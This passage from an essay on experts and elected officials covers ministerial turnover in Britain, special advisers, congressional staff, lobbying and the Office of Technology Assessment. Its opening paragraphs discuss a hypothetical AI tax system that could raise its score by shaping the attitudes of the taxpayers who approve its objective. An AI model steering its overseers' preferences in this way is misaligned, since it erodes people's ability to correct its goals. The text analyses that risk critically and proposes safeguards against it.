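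Mökander and Schroeder see a benefit in having to write the goal down, because citizens can then debate it. Many people who can't follow the tax code can still argue about whether to help the poorest first. But politicians often agree on a law because each of them can read a different aim into it, which they couldn't do with an exact formula. The assumption that a whole country agrees on the goal, which Mökander and Schroeder themselves call unrealistic, leaves out much of what parliaments do.

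A pragmatist would also need to be able to revise the goal after seeing the results. The system in the thought experiment continually revises the taxes, but only people can revise the objective function. Mökander and Schroeder argue that even this safeguard could weaken, because the system would learn how to shape what taxpayers want. For example, if it found that people accept higher taxes after some change in how they pay, it could make that change to raise its score. If citizens were asked five years later whether they still approved of the goal, their answers would reflect preferences the system had helped form.

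Ordinary taxes also shape attitudes. Mökander and Schroeder cite research suggesting that Americans dislike paying tax partly because they think everyone else gets a better deal from the exemptions, while Sweden's tax system is simpler and more open. But the AI system would search for whichever changes in attitude raised its score. Parliament could make this harder by denying the system data on people's attitudes. It could also give the objective function an expiry date, after which the system would have to stop until members voted again. Before that vote, members would need evidence from someone who does not run the system about what the formula left out, such as whether people had begun to work less or leave the country.

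## Westminster ministers: short tenure, permanent officials and special advisers

Weber saw no harm in British ministers knowing less than their permanent officials. Two Victorian writers had already asked whether people who knew so little about a department should be in charge of it.

### The case for the amateur

Walter Bagehot, a banker who edited The Economist, defended the practice in *On Changes of Ministry*, a chapter of *The English Constitution* (1867). He began with its drawbacks. Lord Cranborne had never paid attention to India, but in 1866 he was put in charge of it because the House of Commons had fallen out with the previous government over electoral reform. Ministers who may lose their posts for such reasons have little reason to master their work, and what they do learn leaves with them. Bagehot thought an outgoing minister could no more pass on his judgement than a school's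 head boy could pass on his experience to the next one.

Bagehot still wanted an outsider in charge, because he thought officials left to themselves come to care more about routine than results. An outsider can ask why an applicant has to explain his business to five clerks on five papers when one clerk and one paper would do. Bagehot compared this arrangement with the London joint-stock banks, where directors who had never trained as bankers did well alongside a manager who had.

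The comparison makes ministers look better able to check their experts than they are. A bank's directors can see every year whether it has made money, while a minister may never learn whether a flood wall was the right height. Any layman can recognise the fault in the five papers once he looks at them, but the minister with one day to approve the wall could ask questions of that kind all afternoon and not discover that his engineers had fitted the wrong curve.

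Bagehot also argued that officials need their minister. In the 1830s Parliament gave responsibility for poor relief to three commissioners, with no minister to defend them in the Commons. Members attacked the commission until the government had to dissolve it and put a politician in charge. An official who lets her minister make a disastrous mistake therefore endangers her own protector. But the minister in Bagehot's account studies his subject when the opposition attacks, in order to win the vote. He can learn a great deal this way without checking anything his officials have told him.

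John Stuart Mill, who had spent most of his working life as an official of the East India Company, was more critical of amateurs. His *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) distinguished controlling the business of government from doing it. He thought an assembly should control everything but administer nothing, because an assembly that rules on individual administrative decisions is "inexperience sitting in judgment on experience". It should make sure that the right people take those decisions. He thought a large assembly was nearly as unfit to write laws as to administer, and wanted a very small committee of trained people to write them.

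Mill had also seen some of the ablest new ministers make their subordinates laugh by announcing, as a discovery, an idea that everyone in the office had once had and dropped after more thought. He believed that nobody can judge when to depart from a rule without knowing its purpose. On this view, Bagehot's minister is right to ask about the five papers, but he should allow that there may be a good answer, and he needs a way to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

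### Permanent, but experts in what?

The officials had only recently become a profession. In 1854 Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan reported to Parliament that patronage had filled government offices with too many idle and incapable people. They proposed competitive examinations and promotion on merit. They wanted officials to be subordinate to ministers but able enough to advise and "to some extent, influence" them, so they intended officials to have the influence that later worried Weber.

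British governments introduced open competition slowly, and for most departments only from 1870. The examinations for the best posts rewarded a general education, such as a degree in classics or mathematics. Britain therefore acquired permanent officials who were not specialists in their departments' work. Prussia's senior officials, by contrast, had trained in law.

A committee under Lord Fulton attacked this arrangement in 1968, complaining that the civil service still followed the philosophy of the amateur, or "generalist". Administrators who moved from one subject to another held the top posts, while scientists and engineers advised from lower down and rarely reached the top. The committee wanted administrators to specialise in a broad area, such as economic or social policy, and specialists to be able to rise into management. One member, Lord Simey, thought the criticism unfair to the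 service. Governments created a staff college and merged some grades, but generalists continued to run most departments.

A generalist official does know things that a new minister doesn't, such as how to get a proposal past the Treasury, which promises the department has already made, and how to turn an engineer's findings into a choice that a politician can make in an evening. Weber counted knowledge of administrative procedure as technical knowledge, so by his definition she is an expert. But if the minister asks her whether the hydrology is sound, she has to take the engineer's word for it, and the minister then relies on her answer.

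### Two reshuffles in ten months

Since 1997 the average cabinet minister has stayed in post for less than two years, according to *Government reshuffles*, a report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. An earlier report with the same title, from Boris Johnson's time as prime minister, counted 18 housing ministers since 1997. It also counted six work and pensions secretaries in four years, while their department was trying to introduce Universal Credit, a single benefit to replace several older ones.

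In September 2025 Keir Starmer planned to move a few junior ministers. Then his deputy, Angela Rayner, resigned over an underpaid tax bill, and he reorganised the whole government. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 13 of the 27 ministers who attended cabinet changed jobs or left, the highest share in any prime minister's first reshuffle since at least 1979. Every minister at the Department for Business and Trade left the department. Shabana Mahmood became the tenth home secretary in ten years, counting Suella Braverman's two spells separately.

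Ten months later Andy Burnham replaced Starmer and reorganised the government again. By the end of his first week, 82 ministers had new roles and 24 had never served in government before, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*. Thirteen of the 22 full cabinet members were in new posts. Burnham replaced all eight ministers in the Cabinet Office and the whole team at the Northern Ireland Office. The new Northern Ireland ministers took over a contentious bill on the legacy of the Troubles.

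Other departments changed much less. Work and Pensions kept six of its seven ministers, Education gained only one new minister, and the Ministry of Defence kept its junior ministers under a new secretary of state. Some of the 82 had resigned from Starmer's government and were returning to office, and one of the new Cabinet Office ministers had worked there until June. The count of new roles therefore somewhat overstates the new ministers' inexperience.

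Departments can disappear as quickly as ministers do. On his first day Burnham abolished the three-and-a-half-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and divided its work among three other departments, with AI policy going to the Cabinet Office. In *The Moving Ministry*, Kattel (2026) contrasts this with continental European governments, whose departments rest on law and may take years to reorganise. He thinks the British approach can help a state adapt, but that expertise and trust build up only in organisations that last.

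### Why German ministers last longer

The Johnson-era report found that a British secretary of state stays in office almost a year less than a German one. The Institute attributes longer tenure abroad mainly to the separation of the executive from the legislature. A president can choose ministers for their qualifications, and may hesitate to move them if the legislature has to approve each appointment.

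That explanation fits the United States but not Germany, where ministers depend on a parliamentary majority and mostly sit in the Bundestag. Coalitions probably matter more. German parties divide the ministries between them when they form a government, and a chancellor who moved another party's minister would break the bargain that keeps him in office. A British prime minister with a single-party majority can use posts to reward allies and weaken rivals whenever he likes.

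German ministers can also send their most senior officials into early retirement without giving a reason. A British minister can influence the choice of a new permanent secretary, for instance by adjusting the job description, but cannot simply remove the one already in post. German ministers therefore have more time to learn and more say over which officials they learn from.

### How a short stay makes ministers dependent

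A new minister has to learn the subject, get to know his officials and the outside groups they deal with, and decide whether he agrees with his predecessor's priorities. Durrant observes in *Burnham’s first reshuffle should resist a sweeping change of junior ministers* that the whole department slows down while the minister does this.

The model of formal and real authority gives a rough idea of how much influence a minister loses while he is learning. Suppose he again starts by understanding 20% of his files while his official understands 90%, but improves steadily to 50% by the end of the first year and then stops improving. Over his whole stay, her view prevails in about 59% of cases if he leaves after one year, 52% if he leaves after two and just under 50% if he leaves after three. The third year makes little difference here, but it matters more if the subject is harder. If he needs three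 years to reach 50%, her view prevails in 63% of cases if he leaves after two years and about 59% if he stays for the third.

A new minister works from an inherited agenda while he is learning. The Institute for Government's *Seven things we learned from Keir Starmer’s first reshuffle* (2025) records that after the September 2025 reshuffle, 16 government bills were going through Parliament and most of the departments responsible had new leaders. In some cases both the secretary of state and the minister handling the bill had changed. A minister who takes over a bill partway through has to defend choices he took no part in, and the officials on the bill team are often the only people at hand who can explain them.

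Short tenure also takes away one of the few checks open to a layman, which is to compare an adviser's forecasts with what happened. If the flood wall takes five years to build, a minister who serves for two will have left before its final cost can be compared with the engineer's estimate. He also has less reason to care about the cost, because a successor will answer for it.

His successor could look up the old forecasts, but ministers have a poor collective memory. By convention, when a different party takes office, its ministers do not see the previous government's papers, although officials do. When officials tell a new minister that the department has already tried his idea and it failed, they may be sparing him the embarrassment that Mill described, or they may never have liked the idea, and he can't easily find out which.

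In 1998 the American political scientist John Huber tried to measure some of this damage by studying governments' efforts to hold down health spending in many parliamentary democracies. He distinguished the fall of a government from changes in who holds which post, since a government can survive while its ministers swap jobs, or fall and return with the same people. He found that governments controlled health costs less well where posts changed hands more often. This supports the complaint about reshuffles, but it concerns health costs and does not show whether officials got their way more often under inexperienced ministers. Troubled politics may also lead some countries both to reshuffle more and to spend less carefully.

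A minister's ignorance can hurt his officials. They need him to win money from the Treasury and time in Parliament, which a beginner does badly. He may also drop a plan they have spent two years on, even if he depends on them for all his information.

### Officials change jobs too

Weber's argument depends on officials staying in their jobs. The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019) found that British civil servants, especially senior ones, changed jobs much faster than their counterparts abroad or in private firms. Managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years, about as long as their ministers. Several departments, including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, lost a quarter of their staff every year. At that rate, if every official is equally likely to leave, a team will keep only 24% of its original members through a five-year project.

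More recent figures look better, but they exclude moves within a department, which the government doesn't publish. An official who leaves flood policy for fisheries, for example, isn't counted. The Institute for Government puts turnover, meaning people who left the civil service or moved to another department, at 12.7% in 2023/24 and 8.9% in 2024/25. At the lower rate, 63% of a team would still be in its department after five years. The Institute suspects that recruitment freezes caused much of the fall by leaving fewer vacancies to move to. Many officials still have an incentive to move, because they have to change jobs to get a pay rise.

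There were also 12 changes among the permanent secretaries who head departments between the 2024 election and January 2026. Five departments had both a secretary of state appointed in September 2025 and a permanent secretary appointed since the election. But the new permanent secretaries all had long careers in the civil service, and half had already held a very senior post in the department they now ran.

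In some offices, a minister who arrived in September takes advice from an official who arrived in June, and neither has training in the subject. This weakens Weber's picture of the seasoned expert, but the official still has an advantage over the minister. She has the files and colleagues who know where to look in them, while he sees only what she sends him. She may also be less able to warn him of problems. An official who has never seen a flood scheme go wrong will pass on the engineers' estimate as confidently as they gave it, when a more experienced official might have questioned it.

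The number of officials in the policy profession, who work most closely with ministers, grew by 116% in a decade, but the Institute for Government sees no clear sign that ministers feel better served. To reduce turnover, the government could try paying officials more for staying in the same job, as it already does for some digital specialists. The Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some posts and has one of the lowest turnover rates.

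### What ministers say about it

The most famous account comes from Richard Crossman, whom Harold Wilson made minister of housing in 1964. In his diaries, published after his death, he compared his first days in the department to being in a padded cell. Everyone was deferential, and officials controlled whom he saw and what he read. He noticed that if he moved a paper from his in-tray to his out-tray without comment, the department would deal with it and he need never see it again. The overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model similarly leaves decisions to subordinates.

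Crossman also described how his permanent secretary, Dame Evelyn Sharp, fought to stop a new ministry from taking over planning, and largely won. He makes her sound formidable, but here she was defending his department's powers as well as her own.

The diaries are vivid, but they are one man's account, dictated at weekends and intended for publication. Crossman also had a theory to test before he became a minister. In a 1963 introduction to Bagehot's *The English Constitution*, he had argued that power had passed from the cabinet to the prime minister, and he went into government hoping to show how the system really worked.

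Recent ministers complain more about time and speed. Darren Jones, a Treasury minister after the 2024 election, told the Institute that it took him about a month to realise he had to make time to step back and think. Savur quotes him in *One year in post* and notes that most of Starmer's ministers had never served in government. Starmer began by promising officials his respect, then said five months later that too many were "comfortable in the tepid bath of managed decline".

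In interviews like these, ministers report what they noticed. A minister who felt obstructed will remember it and may exaggerate it. But if an official used a bad argument to talk him out of a good idea, he will remember it as sound advice. Ministers' testimony is therefore likely to overstate open resistance and miss the dependence on officials Weber had in mind.

### Special advisers

A minister who knows much less than his permanent officials could bring in his own advisers. Wilson's government introduced special advisers in 1964, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. Some early advisers were distinguished economists, such as Nicholas Kaldor, who advised on tax and could argue with Treasury officials as an equal. Fulton's committee also wanted to let ministers appoint a few experts on temporary terms. When Wilson returned to power in 1974, he set up a policy unit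 in Downing Street and let cabinet ministers appoint political advisers more widely. An act of 2010 gave special advisers a basis in statute and requires the government to report their number and cost every year.

There were 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, up from 130 a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026). That is the highest number on record (Dunton, 2026, *Spad numbers rocket to all-time high under Starmer*). John Major had fewer than 40 in the 1990s. Special advisers cost £17.9 million in 2025/26, up from £16.7 million the year before. The Institute attributes the increase to severance pay, but the Cabinet Office's table shows that severance fell from £3.1 million to £0.2 million, while salaries rose from £9.5 million to £12.4 million. The earlier year included a general election, which automatically ends every special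 adviser's appointment.

The 159 special advisers were few compared with the 557,635 civil servants, and 54 of them worked for the prime minister. The environment secretary, whose department handles flood policy, had five, one of whom she shared with the energy secretary. Her department had employed about 13,400 officials the previous autumn. Junior ministers generally have no special advisers of their own, so the minister who has to approve the flood wall would probably have to borrow one from the secretary of state.

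Whether special advisers supply counter-expertise depends on whom a minister picks. Some deal with the press rather than policy. The official list gives advisers' pay but not their duties or qualifications, so nobody can use it to count the specialists. In March 2026 three of the chancellor's eight advisers belonged to her Council of Economic Advisers, which suggests an economic role. Gordon Brown had a council of the same name when he was chancellor. *Special Advisers*, a collection of statistics on them, notes that Ed Miliband was a member of Brown's council and that Ed Balls informally chaired it. Both knew economics and later sat in the cabinet as Labour politicians.

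Ministers seem to value loyalty in their advisers at least as much as knowledge. The former home secretary Alan Johnson told the Institute that he trusted his advisers because he had chosen them himself, and called that closeness crucial. Ministers usually find advisers through the party or by word of mouth, and seldom advertise the jobs. Lord O'Neill, an economist who served as a Treasury minister, criticised bright young advisers who answered only to the secretary of state and produced one idea after another "without always road-testing things in the real world".

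Even in the economists' models, loyalty is useful, because an adviser who wants what the minister wants has no reason to slant his advice. He can also look for options that officials left out because they disliked them, and in a department of thousands that may be the most useful thing he does. But he has less reason to look for flaws in a plan the minister already favours, and loyalty won't help him find a mistake in the hydrology if he has no training in it.

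Special advisers also share ministers' weakness of short tenure. The Institute for Government reports that many of those who came in with Labour in 2024 struggled to work out what their job was, and that officials wanted more direction from them than they got. An adviser who has spent eighteen months learning which engineer to ask, and which of that engineer's forecasts came true, loses his post when the minister moves. Some advisers follow the minister to the next department, where they know no more about the subject than the minister does.

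## Legislative staff and the power to form an independent view

The British environment secretary has five special advisers. A member of the US House of Representatives can employ up to 18 permanent staff and also call on committee staff and research agencies that work for Congress. If politicians can escape the position Weber described by hiring staff, members of Congress have had the best chance to do so.

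### Measuring legislative capacity

Legislative capacity is the staff, money, time and expertise that a legislature can use to form its own view. The Hoover Institution's *Checks in the Balance*, a summary of a book by the political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower, uses a wider definition that also includes the legislature's policymaking powers. These powers matter because members who understand a budget are still no obstacle to a governor if they cannot change it.

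Researchers usually measure a legislature's resources. They count committee staff, who tend to know one policy area well, separately from personal staff, who work for a single member and may spend their time answering letters. They also look at support agencies, members' pay, session length and how long members serve. Pay matters because a legislator on a small salary needs another job, which leaves less time for reading bills.

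The political scientist Peverill Squire built an index of American state legislatures from pay, days in session and staff per member, each as a share of the figure for Congress. A legislature that paid 30% of a congressional salary, met for 25% as many days and had 5% as many staff per member would score 0.20, the average of the three. The index is useful for comparing states, but it doesn't measure what the staff know, so hiring fifty press officers would raise a legislature's score as much as hiring fifty hydrologists.

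### How Congress built its staff

In 1914 the committees of both chambers had little more than 300 staff, and the 96 senators had 72 personal staff. The executive was growing much faster. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, report that the number of federal employees rose from 50,000 in the 1870s to over 500,000 in the 1920s. Committees that needed an expert typically borrowed one from the executive. A committee that borrowed its engineer from the agency building a dam would have gained technical knowledge, but not from a source independent of the agency.

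Congress created the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in 1921 to audit the agencies. President Wilson had vetoed an earlier bill because it let only Congress remove the head of the office. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 made a larger change. Members of both parties supported it after the Depression and the Second World War had greatly enlarged the executive branch. Until then, only two committees had stable staffs that people regarded as expert. The act allowed each committee up to four professional staff, and the number of committee staff nearly doubled in four years. The act also made permanent the small reference service that the Library of Congress had run for members since 1914.

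Congress enlarged that service in 1970 and renamed it the Congressional Research Service (CRS). It set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved. Staff numbers peaked in the 1980s.

### Three agencies and what they supply

CRS mainly supplies technical knowledge. Its analysts answer members' questions and write background reports, but they don't recommend policies. A member considering the flood wall plan could ask an analyst which statistical curves engineers normally fit to river readings and where engineers disagree. The analyst would be less help with readings the agency had withheld.

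GAO is better placed to get official information because it has a legal right to see agencies' records. It audits programmes and investigates agencies, mostly because a committee or a law requires it to. It also makes recommendations and later checks whether agencies followed them. Its right to see records has limits. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of the task force that had written the president's energy policy, but a judge dismissed the case and GAO did not appeal.

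The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress its own source of expertise to set against the executive's. It estimates the cost of bills and forecasts the budget and the economy, work for which members once depended heavily on the president's budget office. It also publishes comparisons of its past forecasts with what happened, so even a new member can look up decades of its errors. A British minister who leaves office before the flood wall is finished never gets to check his engineers' advice in this way.

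### The cuts after 1994

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink Congress's staff. The House cut its committee staff by about a third. Congress also cut GAO's budget by about a quarter over two years and abolished a fourth support agency, the Office of Technology Assessment.

Staff numbers never fully recovered. In the 2024 fiscal year, GAO had about 3,500 employees and a budget of $812 million, CRS had about 600 people and $136 million, and CBO had about 270 people and $70 million. The whole legislative branch, including the Capitol Police and building upkeep, received about $6.8 billion. The federal government spent about $6.8 trillion that year, roughly a thousand times as much.

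The comparison exaggerates the imbalance. Much of the $6.8 trillion went to pensions and medical care. Most of the executive's roughly two million civilian employees, such as nurses in veterans' hospitals and guards in federal prisons, do not advise on policy. But a subcommittee with a few professional staff may have to oversee a department with hundreds of specialists in the subject.

### Does capacity restrain presidents?

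Bolton and Thrower used executive orders, the president's written instructions to officials on how to carry out the law, to test whether a better-staffed Congress holds presidents back. A president whose opponents control Congress has the most to gain from acting without it, but the courts may overturn an order that goes further than existing laws allow. To write laws that leave him little room, Congress needs staff who can research the subject and draft long bills. Bolton and Thrower therefore expected a hostile Congress to lead to more orders when it had few staff and fewer orders when it had many.

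They counted the non-ceremonial orders that presidents issued from 1905 to 2013. Before 1945, presidents issued about 55% more orders a year when the other party held at least one chamber of Congress. From 1945 on, presidents in that position issued about 10% fewer. The size of the committee staff helped predict the change. For a president facing an opposition chamber, the fitted equation predicts roughly 35% more orders when committees have 300 staff and roughly 20% fewer when they have 3,000. The predicted effect switches from more orders to fewer at about 1,100 staff.

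These results are correlations, and the early ones rest on little data. Only six of the 40 years before 1945 had divided government, though other measures of disagreement gave similar results. Bolton and Thrower also used committee staff numbers for 105 years, but estimated 57 of those numbers by drawing a straight line between known figures. Much else changed in the 1930s and 1940s. For example, a 1935 law made the government publish executive orders, so Congress could find out about them whether or not it had more staff. Presidents may also have switched to memoranda and other instruments that the study didn't count.

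Bolton and Thrower, with a colleague, also examined more than 24,000 orders by governors, according to Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019). In *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism in Separation of Powers Systems* (2019), Barber, Bolton and Thrower argue that a governor's restraint depends on whether an opposed legislature can retaliate. Governors were freer to act alone when the parties were far apart and majorities were narrow. Even a well-informed legislature poses little threat to a governor if it can't assemble the votes to reverse an order.

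### When experienced members have to leave

Term limits come closer to an experiment. Between 1990 and 2000, 21 states adopted them for their legislators, mostly through ballot measures. Starting in 1996, the limits forced experienced members out on dates set years earlier. Researchers could compare these states with states that had no limits, without worrying that the members who left were simply the weakest.

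John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that term limits hardly changed what kind of people won seats. But legislators in states with limits reported that governors and officials had more influence over legislation, and that committee chairs and majority leaders had less. In *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005), Thad Kousser similarly found that legislatures with term limits made smaller changes to the governor's proposed budget.

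This is some of the best evidence for Weber's claim that politicians learn their trade by practising it, and that the executive gains when they don't. It isn't a true experiment, because the states that adopted term limits were mostly those that let citizens put laws on the ballot, and these differ from other states in other ways. The survey also measured influence by asking legislators, who may notice a forceful governor more easily than a quietly persuasive official. And besides reducing experience, term limits give members less reason to master subjects they will soon have to drop.

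### Briefing legislators at random

Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student, ran a true experiment in a state legislature with part-time members and few staff, where he was an intern for the bipartisan veterans' caucus. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs. In the session after the committee was abolished, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored, or formally signed up to support, fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Support for other bills did not fall in the same way. This suggests that members had relied on the committee for information, though the drop could have had other causes.

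For the experiment in *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) briefed 76 legislators one at a time over a month, choosing at random which bills to cover with each. For each bill he explained the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law, and left a short research report. Legislators cosponsored the bills he had briefed them on about 60% more often than the others. Because he chose the bills at random, the briefings caused this difference. If briefing everyone would have raised cosponsorships from 100 to 160, then a lack of information was preventing 60 of the 160.

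One bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing criticised it. Legislators who heard the criticism were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. The study of Brazilian mayors could not show how politicians respond to discouraging findings, because the mayors heard only encouraging ones. Zelizer's result comes from only one bill, but it suggests that members responded to the content of the briefings as well as to the attention they received.

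The information also spread. Legislators who shared an office with someone Zelizer had briefed moved nearly 80% as much as those he briefed himself. This happened for bills that reached the floor but not for those that died in committee, apparently because legislators looked for guidance when they would have to vote. In a related experiment, a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills, and the discussion made them more willing to support bills from the other party.

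Briefings on their own persuaded mainly legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, so members' positions moved further apart.

A little staff work can inform legislators without making them independent. Zelizer's subjects supported a bill more when he explained it and less when he criticised it, and nothing in the experiment indicates that they checked his reports. Relying on him, an intern, was probably better than staying uninformed, because he had no reason to mislead them and the caucus included members with different views, some of whom might have objected to a slanted report. A member who hires his own researcher gets the help without colleagues of different views to check it.

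### Lobbyists as extra staff

Legislators who can't get help from staff may accept it from a lobbyist. Lobbyists spend most of their time with members who already agree with them, which is hard to explain if, as people often suspect, they are buying votes or persuading members. The apparent price of votes is also oddly low. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that farm groups had bought votes on a 1985 farm bill by adding only $180 to their campaign contributions. Many research groups with no money to give also get plenty of access, and some congressional offices seek them out.

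Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain these facts by treating lobbying as a gift of labour and information to allies. A member who wants to influence a bill must find the facts, draft amendments, learn where other members stand and negotiate with them. She doesn't have time to do this for every issue she cares about. A lobbyist who does some of the work for her makes one of those issues less work to pursue. Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant. It doesn't change the member's opinions, but she does more on that issue.

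Such help is worth most to a thinly staffed office. Suppose a lobbyist for flood insurers offers 20 hours of research and drafting a week. An office with 40 staff hours a week for legislation gains 50%, while one with 200 gains 10%. If the member with the smaller office cares equally about floods and school meals, and nobody offers free work on school meals, she will probably get more done on floods. Even if no member sells anything or votes differently, a legislature full of such members will work hardest on the problems of people who can afford lobbyists.

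Hall and Deardorff's theory fits known patterns, but that is weaker evidence than an experiment. They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, though they think this is relatively uncommon. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. A nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyists did. If lobbyists are poor persuaders, they have good reason to help legislators who already agree with them instead.

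Such help can reduce legislators' dependence on officials. Hall and Miler apply the theory to oversight, arguing that lobbyists subsidise legislators who want to challenge an agency's decisions. For example, a builders' association that thinks a flood map puts too much land in the flood zone can pay a hydrologist to check the agency's figures and give the results to a sympathetic legislator. This counter-expertise may well find a real mistake, but the builders will pay for it only when they think the agency has overestimated the risk. The future residents of the new houses would be harmed if the agency had underestimated it, but they have no association yet to pay for a review.

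### Depending on one's own aides

Even a member's own staff may steer her, although they seem safer than lobbyists or officials. She chooses them and, unlike a minister with a permanent secretary, can dismiss them. Their careers also depend on a reputation for loyalty. But Michael Malbin, who did fieldwork in Congress in the 1970s, found in *Unelected Representatives* that many were entrepreneurs who shaped legislation on their own initiative. Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan later found that members who had employed the same senior staff behaved more alike than otherwise expected, though members may hire from colleagues they already resemble in ways that researchers can't measure.

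Loyal aides can also be wrong about things they are supposed to know. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports an August 2016 survey that asked senior staff in every congressional office what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. The paper compares their answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Over 80% of the staff said constituents' views or messages mattered a great deal to their advice, but most misjudged those views badly. For instance, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

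Aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal groups also made larger errors in judging constituents' views. Aides with long experience in Congress were no more accurate, nor were those working for a member in a close race. These findings are correlational. The researchers could not separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones, and aides who already misjudge their district may prefer groups that share their view of it.

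To study causes, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues included two experiments in the survey. One hid a sensitive item in a list, as Blom-Hansen and colleagues did with officials. The item was having gained a new perspective on a policy from a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. Adding it raised the average number of items aides reported from 2.84 to 3.30, which implies that about 45% of aides had changed their perspective after speaking to a contributor. But with so few respondents, the 95% margin of error runs from zero to nearly everyone. The question also doesn't establish that the money made the difference, because a contributor may have had a good argument.

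In the other experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. 62% of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions when the writers were described as employees of a large local company, but only 34% did when they were described as ordinary constituents. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the difference is good evidence of a causal effect. However, the scenario was imaginary, and each group had only 17 to 36 aides. The whole survey had 101 respondents, fewer than one in ten of those invited.

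This evidence shows that a member can avoid adopting the officials' view of a problem but adopt her chief of staff's instead. She may be slower to notice her chief of staff's influence than an agency's, because she expects an agency to have its own interests and thinks of her chief of staff as being on her side. The evidence doesn't test whether aides understand flood models or bank capital rules.

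### What members want staff for

Members decide what most of their staff do, and many need them for work more pressing than policy. In 2017 Trent Kelly, a Republican from Mississippi, kept ten of his seventeen aides in his district, and eight of the ten dealt with constituents' problems. Such casework can be valuable, since someone who can't get a veteran's pension paid is a good source of information about the pensions office. But casework rarely prepares a member to question an agency's statistics. In an earlier survey that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite, nearly half of congressional staff said their office had moved resources from other work to handling constituents' messages.

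Party competition also draws staff away from policy. In *Insecure Majorities* (2016), the political scientist Frances Lee traced the growth of communications staff in party leaders' offices. She argued that it grew because either party can now hope to win control at the next election, which gives both a reason to spend time making the other look bad.

Members who do want to make laws benefit from experienced staff. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) found that House members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more important ones, between 1994 and 2013. The benefit went mostly to committee chairs, who have the power to use such help, and to the newest members, who most need it, so a mid-career member who doesn't chair a committee may be more sensible to hire a good press officer. The finding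 is another correlation, and ambitious members may both hire better staff and work harder.

Free information does not solve this problem. In *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) ran a field experiment on whether state legislators respond to public opinion and concluded that most did not care to learn what it was. Legislators may be more curious about whether a bill will work, as Zelizer's subjects seem to have been. But members will spend a larger office allowance on expertise only if they want it. Money for committees and shared agencies is harder to divert to letters and press releases, but it is also easier to cut, because few voters will notice even a large cut to an agency they have never heard of.

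## The Office of Technology Assessment and its abolition in 1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied science and technology for the US Congress from the early 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Technology assessment is organised study meant to inform decision-makers about what a technology can do and the consequences of using it. OTA was an unusually ambitious attempt to give elected politicians technical knowledge that did not come from the executive branch.

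### Why Congress wanted its own experts

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes members who felt much like Weber's political dilettante. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said that he and his colleagues were not scientists and had to "take a great deal on faith". That year Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees got their expert advice from the same scientists who had thought of a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. In the 1972 debate on creating OTA, Representative Charles Mosher said that the agencies' experts left Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned". He wanted advisers who would help members ask sharper questions and propose better alternatives.

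Unlike the Reichstag, Congress could already compel officials to testify. It had too few people who could tell whether the testimony was sound.

Peter Blair's book *Congress's Own Think Tank* records the view that OTA was part of Congress's effort to reassert itself against President Nixon, as was the Congressional Budget Office two years later. That can't be the only reason for OTA's creation, because Bartlett, a Democrat, had proposed a similar office in 1963, when his own party held the White House. Some members thought that GAO or CRS could do the work for less, an argument made again in 1995.

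### How the office worked

Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board, and the two chambers took turns supplying its chair. A committee chair could ask for an assessment for himself or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had no right to ask for one on their own.

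Once the board approved a study, OTA's staff decided what it should cover and hired contractors for parts of it. They also set up an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject. The panel commented on the work but did not have to endorse it. Outside reviewers then read the draft. In the finished report, OTA acted much like Roger Pielke's honest broker, setting out several policies Congress could adopt and the likely effects of each without recommending one.

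The 1972 act required executive agencies to give OTA information on request, and the board could issue subpoenas. OTA therefore had both technical knowledge and a legal right to request official information, a combination that few outside advisers have.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995. Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, but contractors and temporary staff brought the total to around 200. OTA produced about 750 publications in all, or more than 30 a year, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments.

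### Lie detectors and explosives

In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more to find out who was leaking classified information. According to The New Republic, Congress asked OTA whether the machines could do what their supporters promised. OTA concluded that a lie detector could register signs of stress but could not reliably distinguish lying from other causes of anxiety.

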